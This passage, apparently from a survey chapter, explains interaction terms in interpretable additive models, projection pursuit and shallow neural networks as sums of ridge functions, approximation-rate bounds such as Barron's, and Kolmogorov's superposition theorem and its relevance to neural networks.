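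A reader who saw only the variant's plots might conclude that race plays no role, even though other inputs could be carrying its effect. Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread effects across inputs, because people are more likely to notice a possible bias in them, but they do not claim that the resulting curves are causally correct. They also report that the variant predicts less well for minorities, but the evidence is thin. Its loss was 6 percent higher for the 31 Asian defendants and 2 percent lower for the 11 Native Americans.

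Correlation can also produce false pairs. Lou and colleagues simulated data with a true interaction between x_1 and x_2, and an input x_6 that had a correlation of 0.95 with x_1. FAST also selected the false pair of x_2 and x_6. During fitting, the weight of the false pair fell quickly because the true pair explained the data better. This correction works only if the true pair is also in the model and x_1 and x_6 differ enough in the data to separate their effects.

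Even for a single input, the plot depends on the kind of curve fitted. In an intensive-care data set, patients without a blood oxygenation measurement had been given the average value, 332. These patients were mostly healthier, so the true risk drops sharply at that value. The EBM showed the drop, but a cubic spline could not follow it and was distorted between 300 and 600.

### How much a person has to read

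A model with 20 inputs and all 190 pairs takes 210 plots to show in full. To see how changing one input would affect a particular prediction, a reader needs that input's curve and 19 surfaces. The surfaces are also harder to trust than the curves, because large parts of them often contain no data. Dimitriadis and colleagues found detailed structure in such empty regions of their plots.

For larger models, one can read the terms that matter for a single case. Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA²M with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it matched boosted trees in accuracy (0.783 for both). When they sorted the terms by contribution to one high-risk patient's risk, the top four were counts of earlier hospital stays, followed by large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug. Usually fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient. People can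 therefore understand an individual prediction, but the whole model still needs checking, because a dangerous curve may affect only patients whose predictions nobody examines.

One can also simplify the surfaces. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) builds a model entirely from pair terms. Each term is a single smooth hill or valley with elliptical contours, and it may be steeper on one side than on the other. Eight numbers describe it: the height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle and four widths. Training also selects the two inputs for each term. The table compares a model with 15 such terms with EBMs and boosted trees. The first three rows give the root-mean-square error (lower is better), and the last three give the accuracy measure used in the pneumonia study (higher is better).

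| Data set | EBM, no pairs | BAM, 15 terms | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Bicycle hires | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Titanic survival | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 | 0.838 |
| High income | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.823 |

On most of these data sets, BAM is close to an EBM without pairs, and slightly worse on four of the six. On bicycle hires, however, pairs halve the EBM's error, and 15 simple hills achieve about two thirds of that reduction. Koike predicts the number of hires directly, so using a logarithmic link might achieve some of this gain without any pairs. With default settings for both, the EBM with pairs beats XGBoost by small margins on four data sets.

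Readers can check a three-term BAM of the Titanic data against history. One hill raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, a valley lowers it for adults in third class, and another hill raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. These terms are not pure interactions, since the first hill also raises the average for all women. Training depends on its random starting point, so Koike runs it ten times and keeps the best fit. It is still not known whether other sets of hills would predict equally well.

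## Sums of functions of linear combinations: projection pursuit and one-hidden-layer networks

A pair term represents the product xy with a surface. Two curves are enough if the model can first combine the inputs linearly:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, where each term is a quadratic function of one linear combination of the inputs. It is therefore an additive model of order 1 in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. In the original coordinates, every additive model of order 1 has an error of at least 1/4 somewhere on the unit square.

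A ridge function has the form g(a·x), where g is a function of one variable and a·x = a_1x_1 + … + a_dx_d. With two inputs, it is constant along every line perpendicular to a, so its graph looks like a sheet of corrugated iron. Only the direction of a matters, because changing g can offset any change in its length.

Ridge functions handle some high-order interactions easily. Parity on k inputs defeats every sum of functions of k − 1 inputs, but it depends only on how many inputs equal −1, and so on their sum. It is a single ridge function:

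x_1x_2…x_k = cos(π(k − x_1 − … − x_k)/2) when every x_i is −1 or 1

Products of continuous inputs take more terms. For three inputs,

xyz = [(x+y+z)³ − (x+y−z)³ − (x−y+z)³ − (−x+y+z)³]/24

and the same pattern for k inputs uses 2^(k−1) directions, or 512 for ten inputs.

### Finding the directions from data

Friedman and Stuetzle (1981), in *Projection Pursuit Regression*, gave a method that learns both the directions and the curves. It starts with the outcome minus its mean as the residuals, and then repeats these steps:

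1. For a candidate direction a, compute z = a·x for every row and smooth the residuals against z. The score of a is the fraction of the residual variance that this curve explains.
2. Search numerically for the direction with the highest score.
3. If the score is below a threshold (0.1 in the paper's examples), stop. Otherwise add the curve to the model, readjust the earlier curves by backfitting, and compute new residuals.

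All the smoothing takes place in one dimension, where data are dense. In the full space of ten inputs, a cube that holds 10 percent of evenly spread data must cover about 80 percent of each input's range.

Friedman and Stuetzle tested the method on 200 noisy values of xy, with both inputs between −1 and 1. On that square, a sum f(x) + g(y) explains none of the variance of xy, but the best single function of x + y explains 11/15 of it (73 percent). The search found the directions (0.71, 0.70) and (0.72, −0.69), almost exactly the two diagonals, with a parabola along each. The third direction scored below the threshold.

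The search can get stuck at a direction that is only locally the best. Friedman and Stuetzle considered this a minor problem, since a later round can still find a direction that an earlier one missed. They saw a bigger problem in functions that vary equally strongly in all directions. Every ridge function extends across the whole space, so to represent a narrow peak around one point in ten dimensions, for example, a model needs many ridge functions that add up at the peak and cancel elsewhere.

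### One hidden layer as a sum of ridge functions

A neural network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = c + Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j)

The activation σ is a fixed one-variable function, such as the logistic function or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). Each term is one unit of the network, a ridge function with profile σ. Training can change only its direction, steepness, position and height. A network with N units and d inputs has (d + 2)N + 1 parameters.

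Units that share a direction can together approximate a curve of any shape. For example, ten ReLU units and a constant can form a piecewise linear function with ten pieces. If each piece spans an interval of length 0.4, the function can follow z²/4 from −2 to 2 and lie above it by at most 0.01. A network with 20 units can then approximate xy to within 0.01 on the square [−1, 1]² by using one such function for x + y and subtracting another for x − y. Projection pursuit fits a flexible curve along each of a few directions, whereas a network combines many units that all use the same fixed activation function.

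In 1989, three groups proved that networks with S-shaped activations are universal approximators. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) then showed, in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, that networks with one hidden layer and a continuous activation σ are universal if and only if σ is not a polynomial.

One-hidden-layer networks with a polynomial activation σ are not universal approximators, because adding units cannot raise the network's degree above that of σ. With σ(z) = z², two units represent xy exactly, but a network of any size is a polynomial of degree at most two, so it cannot approximate every cubic polynomial.

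For the other direction, Pinkus (2005), in *Density in Approximation Theory*, gives a short proof in two parts. The first part shows that sums of ridge functions are universal if the model can choose any directions. Powers of linear combinations add up to any product of inputs, as the formula for xyz illustrates, so they produce every polynomial, and polynomials are universal. (Persi Diaconis and Mehrdad Shahshahani had proved in 1984 that projection pursuit models are universal.)

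The second part builds each one-variable curve from copies of σ. Suppose σ is smooth. For a small h,

[σ(b + hx) − 2σ(b) + σ(b − hx)]/h² ≈ σ″(b)·x²

so a few units imitate x², provided that σ″(b) is not zero. Higher differences give higher powers in the same way. If σ is not a polynomial, then for every k there is some b where its k-th derivative is not zero, so units can imitate all powers of x and therefore every continuous curve. If σ has kinks, one first smooths it by averaging shifted copies. The construction is not practical, since h = 0.01 already means multiplying the units by 10,000 and relying on them to cancel.

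### Why a fixed list of directions is not enough

Adding x + y to the directions x and y makes xy representable, because xy = [(x + y)² − x² − y²]/2. But other functions remain out of reach. Consider the hexagon with corners, in order,

(0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,0), (2,−1), (1,−1)

and give them alternating plus and minus signs. Each value of x that occurs belongs to one plus corner and one minus corner. The same is true of y and of x + y. The signed sum of any model g(x) + h(y) + k(x + y) is therefore zero. For x²y the signed sum is −2, so every such model misses x²y by at least 2/6 = 1/3 at one of the corners. The directions x + y, x − y and y do represent this function:

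x²y = [(x + y)³ − (x − y)³ − 2y³]/6

Three directions are therefore enough for x²y, but they must be chosen to suit that function. Adding directions only makes the polygon larger, and a small copy of it still fits inside any region with an interior. So for every finite list of directions, some continuous function has a positive error floor, just as with the original axes.

A set of directions is universal exactly when no nonzero polynomial whose terms all have the same degree is zero on every direction in the set. Pinkus gives this condition, which Vostrecov and Kreines found in 1961. The directions (1,0) and (0,1) fail because the polynomial uv is zero on both. With two inputs, such a polynomial of degree k can be zero on at most k different directions, so any infinite set of directions is universal. With three inputs, an infinite set can still fail, for example if all the directions lie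 in one plane.

### Barron's bound on the number of units

Universality does not tell us how many units a network needs. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, answered this for functions that are a sum or integral of waves. If the wave with frequency vector w has amplitude A(w), define

C = ∫ |w|·A(w) dw

C adds up the amplitudes of all the waves, giving more weight to those that oscillate faster. Barron proved that, for inputs within distance r of the origin, some network with N units has a squared error of at most

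(2rC)²/N

The error is averaged over the inputs, which can have any distribution, and σ can be any function that goes from 0 to 1 like the logistic function. The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs.

The proof works like an opinion poll.

1. Each wave is a ridge function, and a fine staircase along its direction approximates it. After rescaling, f − f(0) is an average of infinitely many steps, each with a height of at most 2rC.
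2. Draw N steps at random from this population and average them. One random step has a variance of at most (2rC)² at any point, so the average has an expected squared error of at most (2rC)²/N.
3. At least one possible draw must do as well as the expectation. Replacing its steps by steep sigmoids gives the network.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of units and not on how many directions the space contains, much as the accuracy of a poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

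But C itself can grow with the number of inputs. A single wave with amplitude 1 and frequency 4.5 has C = 4.5, and for r = 1 the bound guarantees a squared error of 0.01 with 8,100 units. A sum of a million waves of the same frequency in different directions, each with amplitude 0.001 and a random sign, has a typical size of only about 0.7 because the waves largely cancel. Yet its C is 4,500, and the bound requires 8.1 billion units for the same error. The number of substantially different waves at a given frequency grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a function of ordinary size can have an exponentially large C.

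Barron shows that many functions avoid this. For the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d. For a ridge function with a direction of length 1, C does not depend on d. Sums and products of functions with moderate C often have moderate C, but smoothness alone does not guarantee a moderate C. Barron describes C as typically exponential in d for functions that depend only on the distance from the origin. The radius can also grow with the dimension, since inputs that each run from −1 to 1 fill a cube whose corners lie √d from the centre.

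### The advantage over fixed basis functions

The tensor-product splines of the earlier sections are fixed basis functions, because only their coefficients depend on the target. Barron proved that for functions with a given bound on C, no choice of N fixed basis functions has a worst-case squared error that falls faster than N^(−2/d). With 20 inputs, halving the error at this rate takes 1,024 times as many basis functions, while a network needs at most twice as many units under Barron's bound.

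The proof considers 2N uncorrelated waves, each with mean square 1. N basis functions can capture at most N of the total mean square of 2N, so they miss at least half the mean square of some wave. In high dimensions there are enough low-frequency waves to choose all 2N from them, so the missed wave can have a small C. A network avoids this problem by pointing its units in the directions that the target uses.

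With data, the number of units creates a trade-off between approximation and estimation error. Barron gives a bound on the total squared error for n rows, which is a constant times

C²/N + (Nd/n)·log n

The best choice of N makes this proportional to C·√(d·log(n)/n). With C = 1, ten inputs and all constants set to one, an error of 0.01 takes about 1.4 million rows. Under the same convention, Stone's rates gave about 5,600 rows for ten separate curves and 10 million without any structure. The comparison is rough because the three assumptions about the target differ, but it suggests that free directions require far more data than a sum in the original inputs when such a sum fits.

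Finding the directions is a separate problem. Barron, refining a theorem by Lee Jones, showed that a network built one unit at a time, much as in projection pursuit, can keep the 1/N rate. Each step still requires a nearly optimal new unit, and Barron knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find accurate networks in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

Later work improved the exponent slightly. Mukherjee and Talukdar recount that Makovoz lowered the squared error to order N^(−1−1/d) in 1996. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths*, determined the best possible rates for several activations. For ReLU, they consider weighted sums of units in which the sizes of the weights a_j add up to at most 1 and each unit's w and b together have length 1, along with all limits of such sums. The best squared error on this class falls like

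N^(−1−3/d)

apart from logarithms. With 20 inputs the exponent is 1.15, so Barron's simple sampling argument comes close to the optimum in high dimensions. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the exponent does not improve even if the approximating network only has to limit each a_j separately instead of their total.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

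All these rates count units or parameters, which can be misleading. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give an extreme example, a family of functions with only three parameters:

θ_1 cos(θ_2 cos(⌊θ_3 x⌋))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. This family can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 to any accuracy.

It encodes a step function in θ_2. Rounding θ_3x down divides the interval into steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the inner cosine maps these to cos 0, cos 1, cos 2, …. None of these numbers is a linear combination of the others with rational coefficients, so as θ_2 grows, the outer cosines come arbitrarily close to every combination of values between −1 and 1. We can therefore choose θ_2 to approximate the desired step heights, with θ_1 setting the overall scale.

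The wait for all the hands to be in the right place is long. If each hand is in the right place a hundredth of the time, as for the earlier staircase with 200 steps and an accuracy of 0.01, all 200 are right together only about once in 10^400, so θ_2 has roughly 400 digits. A plain table of 200 heights with two digits each also has 400 digits, so the three-parameter formula saves parameters but not storage.

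Mao and Xu therefore count the bits needed to store an approximation. With m bits, one can specify any function from a list of at most 2^m. They define the metric entropy of a class as the smallest ε for which some list of 2^m functions contains an approximation within ε to every member of the class. No method that stores its answer in m bits can have a smaller worst-case error, whether it uses splines, polynomials or networks.

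A Sobolev ball is the set of functions whose derivatives up to order r have a bounded mean square. Its squared error at m bits is of order m^(−2r/d), compared with m^(−1−3/d) for the ReLU class of Siegel and Xu. The two exponents are equal when r = (d + 3)/2, so the ReLU class is about as small as a Sobolev ball whose smoothness r grows with the number of inputs d.

| Inputs | Exponent for the ReLU class | Derivatives for the same exponent | Exponent with two derivatives |
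|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 1.12 | 14 | 0.16 |
| 125 | 1.024 | 64 | 0.032 |

With 25 inputs, halving the squared error takes 1.9 times as many bits for the ReLU class and 76 times as many for functions with two derivatives. Mao and Xu conclude that the dimension-free rates come from the small size of the target class, not from the network architecture. On a Sobolev ball with 14 derivatives, ordinary polynomials and a network with fixed directions and shifts reach the same exponent.

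This explains why a good rate is possible, but two classes that need the same number of bits can still suit different methods. On the ReLU class, *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* finds networks much more efficient than any fixed basis, and storing the coefficients more precisely cannot close that gap. Free directions therefore help with targets of this kind, but not with the class of all functions that have two derivatives, where the limit on bits applies to every method.

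Counting bits instead of parameters also changes the comparison for deep networks, which have many hidden layers. Some constructions with N parameters reach a squared error of order N^(−4r/d) on a Sobolev ball, twice the usual exponent. But the output of these networks is extremely sensitive to their weights. Mao and Xu allot each weight a number of bits proportional to N², compared with log N for polynomials or networks with one hidden layer. In terms of the total number of bits, the guaranteed exponent is only 4r/(3d), below the optimum of 2r/d. A more careful construction might need fewer bits, but it cannot beat the optimum.

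### What the curves mean to a reader

A ridge function can be plotted as a curve against a linear combination of the inputs, and that combination is sometimes easy to interpret. In air pollution data from San Jose, Friedman and Stuetzle found that temperature minus wind speed, with both on a common scale, was a good indicator of suspended particles. Pollution was roughly constant at low values of this indicator and rose steeply at higher ones. In a particle physics example, nine curves explained over 99 percent of the variance, but one of the directions was (0.14, 0.39, 0.69, 0.51, −0.16, 0.26), a combination of six measurements that is hard to interpret.

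Changing one input moves the position on every curve's horizontal axis, so a reader has to combine all the curves to see that input's effect. A network with 20 inputs and 1,000 units has 20,000 direction weights, and its curves are all copies of σ, so plotting them doesn't show how the inputs affect the output.

The directions are not unique either. For any nonzero number c,

xy = (cx + y/c)²/4 − (cx − y/c)²/4

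With c = 1 the two inputs appear to matter equally. With c = 3 the predictions are identical, but the combinations are 3x + y/3 and 3x − y/3, so a reader could conclude that the function depends mostly on x. The directions in a sum of squares are not unique either, since x² + y² keeps its form in any rotated pair of coordinates. Purification moves effects between pair surfaces and curves, but it does not determine which directions to use.

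As a partial remedy, Friedman and Stuetzle suggest fitting curves in the original inputs first and applying projection pursuit only to the residuals. The additive part then stays as readable as before, and the mixed directions describe only the interactions.

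## Kolmogorov's theorem: exact representation by nested sums

No finite list of linear combinations works for every continuous function, however flexible the curves applied to them. In 1957 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proved that a finite list does work if sums of curves replace the linear combinations. For n ≥ 2 inputs between 0 and 1, every continuous function f is exactly equal to

f(x_1, …, x_n) = Σ_{q=0}^{2n} Φ_q( φ_{q,1}(x_1) + … + φ_{q,n}(x_n) )

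All the functions on the right are continuous and take one variable. The inner functions φ_{q,p} are the same for every f, and only the 2n + 1 outer functions Φ_q depend on f. There are ten inner and five outer functions for two inputs, and 210 inner and 21 outer functions for ten inputs.

Each term of this sum applies a one-variable function to an additive model of order 1, much like a model with a link function. For positive inputs, a single term can represent xy as exp(log x + log y). Logarithms work as inner functions for only a few targets, while Kolmogorov's theorem uses the same inner functions for every continuous target.

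### Hilbert's thirteenth problem

The theorem grew out of a question about equations. The school formula for ax² + bx + c = 0 builds the solution, a function of three coefficients, out of square roots and arithmetic. As Dzhenzher (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Against Bounded Translations*, recounts, Hamilton showed in 1836 that one can reduce any equation of degree seven to

x^7 + ax^3 + bx^2 + cx + 1 = 0

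In 1900 David Hilbert asked, as one of his 23 open problems, whether nested functions of two variables can express this equation's solution x as a function of a, b and c. He expected that they could not, even if they were allowed to be any continuous functions.

Kolmogorov showed in 1956 that any continuous function, of any number of variables, can be built by nesting continuous functions of three variables. In 1957 his student Vladimir Arnold reduced three variables to two, which refuted Hilbert's conjecture for continuous functions. Kolmogorov then showed that continuous functions of one variable and addition are enough. His theorem does not settle Hilbert's question about algebraic functions. Dzhenzher and Freedman (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold stability*, suggest that Hilbert underestimated how badly continuous functions can undermine arguments based on dimension. For example, a continuous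 curve can pass through every point of a square.

Later mathematicians needed fewer functions. George Lorentz showed in 1962 that all the outer functions can be the same, and David Sprecher made do with shifted and rescaled copies of a single inner function. Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, quotes a modern form:

f(x) = Σ_{q=0}^{2n} g( Σ_p b_p ψ(x_p + qa) + c_q )

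Here a, b_p and c_q are fixed numbers and ψ is a fixed monotone function. For ten inputs, this form uses two functions, ψ and g, instead of 231, and only g depends on f.

### A proof for two variables

Dzhenzher and Freedman give a short proof with five overlapping grids. Suppose f is continuous on the unit square, with values between −1 and 1.

1. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into many short cells. Grid 1 leaves out cells 1, 6, 11 and so on, grid 2 leaves out cells 2, 7, 12 and so on, up to grid 5. Each grid is now a row of intervals four cells long, with gaps one cell wide. Gaps of different grids never overlap, so any number lies in a gap of at most one grid.
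2. Use the same intervals on both axes, so that each grid consists of small squares separated by streets. (Arnold called these grids "towns".) A point (x, y) can miss the squares of one grid because of x and those of another because of y. At least three of the five grids therefore have a square that contains it.
3. For each grid q, choose an inner function φ_q that is constant on every interval and runs in a straight line across the gaps. Its values on the intervals are rational numbers, and no two intervals share a value, even in different grids. On any one square, φ_q(x) + √2·φ_q(y) then has a single value r + s√2 with r and s rational. Different pairs of rational numbers give different values, so every square has its own address on the number line.
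4. At each address, let the outer function g be one third of the value of f somewhere in that square. Connect these values by straight lines.
5. If the squares are small enough, f hardly changes within them. At any point, at least three of the five terms are then close to f/3 and add up to about f. The other two lie between −1/3 and 1/3, so the sum misses f by at most slightly more than 2/3.

The error is also a continuous function, so the same steps apply to it with finer squares, and each correction is added to g. *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* (Actor and Knepley, 2017) presents the original proof, in which each round multiplies the error bound by (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of inputs. For two inputs this factor is 5/6, and 26 rounds bring the error below 1 percent, while 20 inputs require 192 rounds. The corrections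 shrink geometrically, so the infinite sum is continuous and equals f exactly.

The number 2n + 1 comes from step 5. With m grids and n inputs, at least m − n grids cover each point and up to n may miss it. If g takes the values f/(m − n), the terms from the grids that miss the point can total as much as n/(m − n), which is less than 1 only if m is at least 2n + 1.

The remaining problem is that later rounds need finer squares with new addresses, but the inner functions must stay the same for all rounds and all targets. Kolmogorov solved this by refining his inner functions at every scale and passing to the limit, while keeping the addresses of different squares apart. Jean-Pierre Kahane found a less explicit argument in 1975. A set of five inner functions is good for a given f if it allows one round of correction. A good set stays good after any small enough change, and any five continuous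 functions can be made good by an arbitrarily small change. By a theorem of Baire, some set is then good for every target in an infinite list, which can be chosen to come arbitrarily close to every continuous function. In this sense almost any inner functions will work, although the argument does not construct any.

The addresses must differ for whole squares, not just for selected points. Actor and Knepley illustrate this with x + √2·y, which takes a different value at every point whose coordinates have finitely many decimal places, but equals 1/2 both at (1/2, 0) and at about (0, 0.354), which lie in different squares. Straight-line inner functions could not have worked, because they would turn the model into a sum of ridge functions with fixed directions.

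### The square as a surface in five dimensions

The five inner sums give each point of the square five coordinates, which map the square to a crumpled surface in five-dimensional space. Every continuous function on this surface is a sum of five functions of one coordinate each, so the outer layer is an additive model of order 1. Such a model cannot represent every continuous function on the flat square, because the square contains closed paths. The crumpled surface contains no closed paths, nor any other finite set of weighted points in which the weights of the points sharing any given coordinate value sum to zero.

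Phillip Ostrand showed in 1965 that any closed, bounded set of dimension n, not just the cube, has 2n + 1 coordinates of this kind. Five are therefore enough for the surface of a sphere. Yaki Sternfeld proved in 1985 that fewer than 2n + 1 are never enough when n is at least 2, so four are too few for the square, even if each can be any continuous function of x and y together.

### Rough inner and outer functions

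The theorem leaves addition as the only function of several variables, but the one-variable functions it uses are very irregular. In most constructions the inner functions resemble staircases, rising from 0 to 1 with zero slope almost everywhere. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C²-Smoothness* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for Sprecher's function ψ with n inputs. A change of h in the input changes ψ by at most a constant times h^s, where s is at most ln 2/ln(2n + 2). With the constant set to one and the largest allowed s, the bound lets a change of one millionth move ψ by up to about 0.005 for two inputs and 0.045 for ten.

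Nobody can smooth the inner functions and keep the theorem. Anatoli Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin considered sums

g_1(q_1(x)) + … + g_m(q_m(x))

where q_1, …, q_m are fixed, continuously differentiable functions of all the inputs and the g_i can be any continuous functions. As Actor and Knepley report, such sums are not even dense in the continuous functions, and they miss some polynomial. Adding any finite number of terms does not help, and neither do rougher outer functions. The error floor for ridge functions with fixed directions is the special case in which every q_i is linear.

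However, Buma Fridman proved in 1967 that the inner functions can have slopes of at most 1 if corners are allowed, and fifty years later Actor and Knepley published an algorithm to compute such a function. It starts with a single interval and repeatedly splits the longest intervals by opening a small gap near the middle. Before each split, it inserts short flat pieces into the shifted copies of the grid so that no point falls into the gaps of two copies. Actor and Knepley hoped that this would answer the complaint that such functions take too much memory and computation to store and evaluate. But their algorithm covers only the inner function, and the outer function is at least as big a problem.

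With K intervals per axis, each grid has K^n cells, each with its own address on the same line. Neighbouring addresses can belong to distant cells, so g may have to change between unrelated values of f over a tiny distance, even if f is smooth.

Dzhenzher gives an explicit version of one round, which lets us count the addresses. Suppose f has values between −1 and 1, so the constant 0 approximates it with an error of at most 1. Suppose also that f changes between any two points by no more than their largest coordinate difference. We allow f to vary by 0.01 within each square or cube. With two inputs, the construction needs 80 intervals per axis, or 6,400 squares in each of the five grids, and guarantees an error of at most 0.68 after one round. With ten inputs, it needs 96 intervals per axis, or about 7 × 10^19 cubes in each of 21 grids, and guarantees an error of at most 0.92.

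So the curse of dimensionality remains, in the irregularity of a single curve, as it must given the limits from counting bits. The curves also don't help a reader understand f. The inner curves look the same whether f predicts house prices or heart disease, and the outer curve is a dense zigzag on which neighbouring points may correspond to very different houses.

Particular functions can escape the roughness. Dzhenzher (2026), in *Algebraic Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem for quantum measurement*, proves a version for polynomials of bounded degree in which the outer functions are polynomials too. More layers can also help. Mukherjee and Talukdar discuss the function

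exp( sin(x_1² + x_2²) + sin(x_3² + x_4²) )

which is a nested sum with three layers of smooth functions. There may be no way to write it with smooth functions in only two layers.

### The dispute over relevance to neural networks

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that Kolmogorov's formula has the structure of a neural network, with the inner functions in one layer and the outer functions in the next. Girosi and Poggio (1989) argued against the theorem's relevance to networks in *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*, partly because the inner functions are far from smooth. The outer functions are also an obstacle, since they depend on f and can vary wildly.

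Stone's rates show why roughness matters for learning. A curve with smoothness p = 0.1 can change by as much as the 0.1 power of the distance between inputs. The best possible squared error for such a curve falls like n^(−1/6), where n is now the number of samples, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. A function of ten inputs with p = 1 has the same rate, so replacing it with a single curve this rough would not improve the rate.

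Universal approximation also does not require exact representation. Cybenko (1989), in one of the first proofs that networks with one hidden layer are universal approximators, called it "asking for too much" to expect a finite sum of fixed sigmoid units to equal a given function. Kurková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, defended the theorem by likewise settling for approximation. Weighted sums of sigmoid units can approximate each of the theorem's one-variable functions as closely as desired, and substituting them gives an ordinary network with two hidden layers.

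Kurková's reply shows that the idea of the proof carries over to real networks, but not that it makes them efficient. It also gives an upper bound on the number of units needed. For functions of bounded slope, the construction in Kurková's *Kolmogorov's Theorem and Multilayer Neural Networks* reaches an error of order 1/m with nm(m + 1) units in the first hidden layer and m²(m + 1)^n in the second. For m = 10, that is 220 and 12,100 units with two inputs, and 1,100 and 2.6 trillion with ten. Schmidt-Hieber notes that this requires more than m^(n+4) weights, while standard methods need about m^n.

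Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved that there is a smooth, increasing activation function that lets a network with two hidden layers of fixed size approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. For ten inputs, the second hidden layer has 63 units. The activation function is not computable. As with the three-parameter cosine formula, a network with few units can still contain a lot of information.

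### Interleaving digits

Schmidt-Hieber treated the outer function differently and gave up continuity of the inner one. The construction combines two inputs into one number by alternating their binary digits, so that x = 0.101 and y = 0.011 give 0.100111. This number is the sum of a function of x, which spreads out the digits of x, and a function of y, which spreads out the digits of y and shifts them by one place. The combined number determines both inputs, so a single outer function can recover f from it.

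In this simple form, g can jump even when f is smooth, because binary addresses just below and just above 0.1 belong to points near (1/2, 1) and (1/2, 0), at opposite edges of the square. Schmidt-Hieber therefore doubles every digit and reads the result in base three. This moves the two addresses apart, to near 1/3 and 2/3, and ensures that close addresses always belong to close points. The new addresses form the Cantor set, the set of numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written in base three without the digit 1.

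On this set, g inherits smoothness from f. If f changes by at most Q times the β-th power of the distance, with β ≤ 1, then

|g(s) − g(t)| ≤ 2^β · Q · |s − t|^(β·log 2/(n·log 3))

With ten inputs and β = 1, the exponent is only 0.063. Even for f(x) = x_10, the outer function g rises by 1/2 between the addresses 0 and 2/3^10, which are 0.00003 apart. But the Cantor set is much smaller than an interval, which makes up for the low exponent, so approximating g takes as many parameters as approximating f directly, up to a constant factor. This no longer holds for β above 1, because g does not become smoother when f does.

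A deep ReLU network can compute the addresses digit by digit. It checks whether x is at least 1/2, which gives the first binary digit, then subtracts that digit's value, doubles the remainder and repeats. For K digits per input, Schmidt-Hieber's network has 2K + 3 hidden layers and an average error proportional to 2^(−βK). The address part needs few parameters, a number proportional to K·n, but the last hidden layer needs 2^(Kn) + 1 units to store the values of f. With seven digits per input, that layer has 16,385 units for two inputs and about 10^21 for ten.

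The total is the best possible order for functions of this smoothness, so the construction is efficient but does not avoid the curse of dimensionality. Schmidt-Hieber concludes that Kolmogorov's formula resembles a deep network more than one with two hidden layers, since most of the layers compute the inner function. Only the last hidden layer depends on f. Schmidt-Hieber compares this to retraining only the last layer of a trained network for a new task. The analogy is loose, because the early layers of real networks depend on their training data, and updating all the layers usually works better.

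### Smooth approximate versions

Song and colleagues constructed approximate superpositions in which every inner and outer function is twice continuously differentiable. The number of outer terms, N, grows with the desired accuracy, so the obstruction found by Vitushkin and Henkin does not apply. For functions of bounded slope, the error is of order 1/N.

Their construction uses N grids with blocks of width 1/N and gaps of width 1/N², each grid shifted by one gap width from the last. Apart from the edges, a coordinate lies in a gap of at most one grid, so with n inputs, any point lies inside a block in at least N − n of the grids. With 100 grids and two inputs, at most two terms are wrong, and each makes up only a small part of the sum. One round is then enough, whereas five grids leave an error of up to 2/3 and require many rounds.

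The inner functions are strictly increasing and smoother than the classical ones. With N = 100 and the setting the paper uses for its plots, their slope never exceeds 1.9, though the bound on their second derivative is about 590 and grows in proportion to N. The outer functions remain difficult because they have to respond to tiny changes in their arguments. The weights of the inputs differ by factors of about N, like the places of a number in base N, to keep the addresses apart. With ten inputs and N = 100, moving x_1 from 0 to 1 changes the argument of the outer function by only about 10^(−18).

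Boris Igelnik and Neel Parikh had stated a stronger result for an earlier construction, in which N terms reach an error of order 1/N with about N^(3/2) parameters, whatever the number of inputs. Song and colleagues found that the derivation fails because it assumes that the derivatives of the inner and outer functions stay below a bound independent of N. The inner functions are flat except in gaps of width 1/N², which have a total length of only about 1/N. A function that rises from 0 to 1 inside these gaps has an average slope of about N there, and its higher derivatives are larger still.

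### Distorting the inner functions

Dzhenzher and Freedman asked how much the inner functions can be distorted before the representation fails. In their setting, an adversary applies a known continuous, invertible distortion to the 2n + 1 inner values of each input before the model adds them up, and only the outer function may change in response. They proved that, for any countable list of distortions fixed in advance, there are inner functions that work for every f and every distortion on the list. The list can include, for example, all invertible linear maps with rational coefficients.

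The order of operations matters because, if the adversary can distort the sums, it can flatten the crumpled surface again, turning the five coordinates of a point into (x, y, 0, 0, 0). The outer layer is then an ordinary additive model in x and y, which cannot represent xy.

The question is open for continuous families of distortions. As the distortion varies gradually, addresses move along the number line and can pass each other. Just before two addresses pass, g must take different values at nearly the same point, so no single bound on its slope holds for the whole family. This happens even if the adversary only shifts each coordinate, provided all terms must share one outer function.

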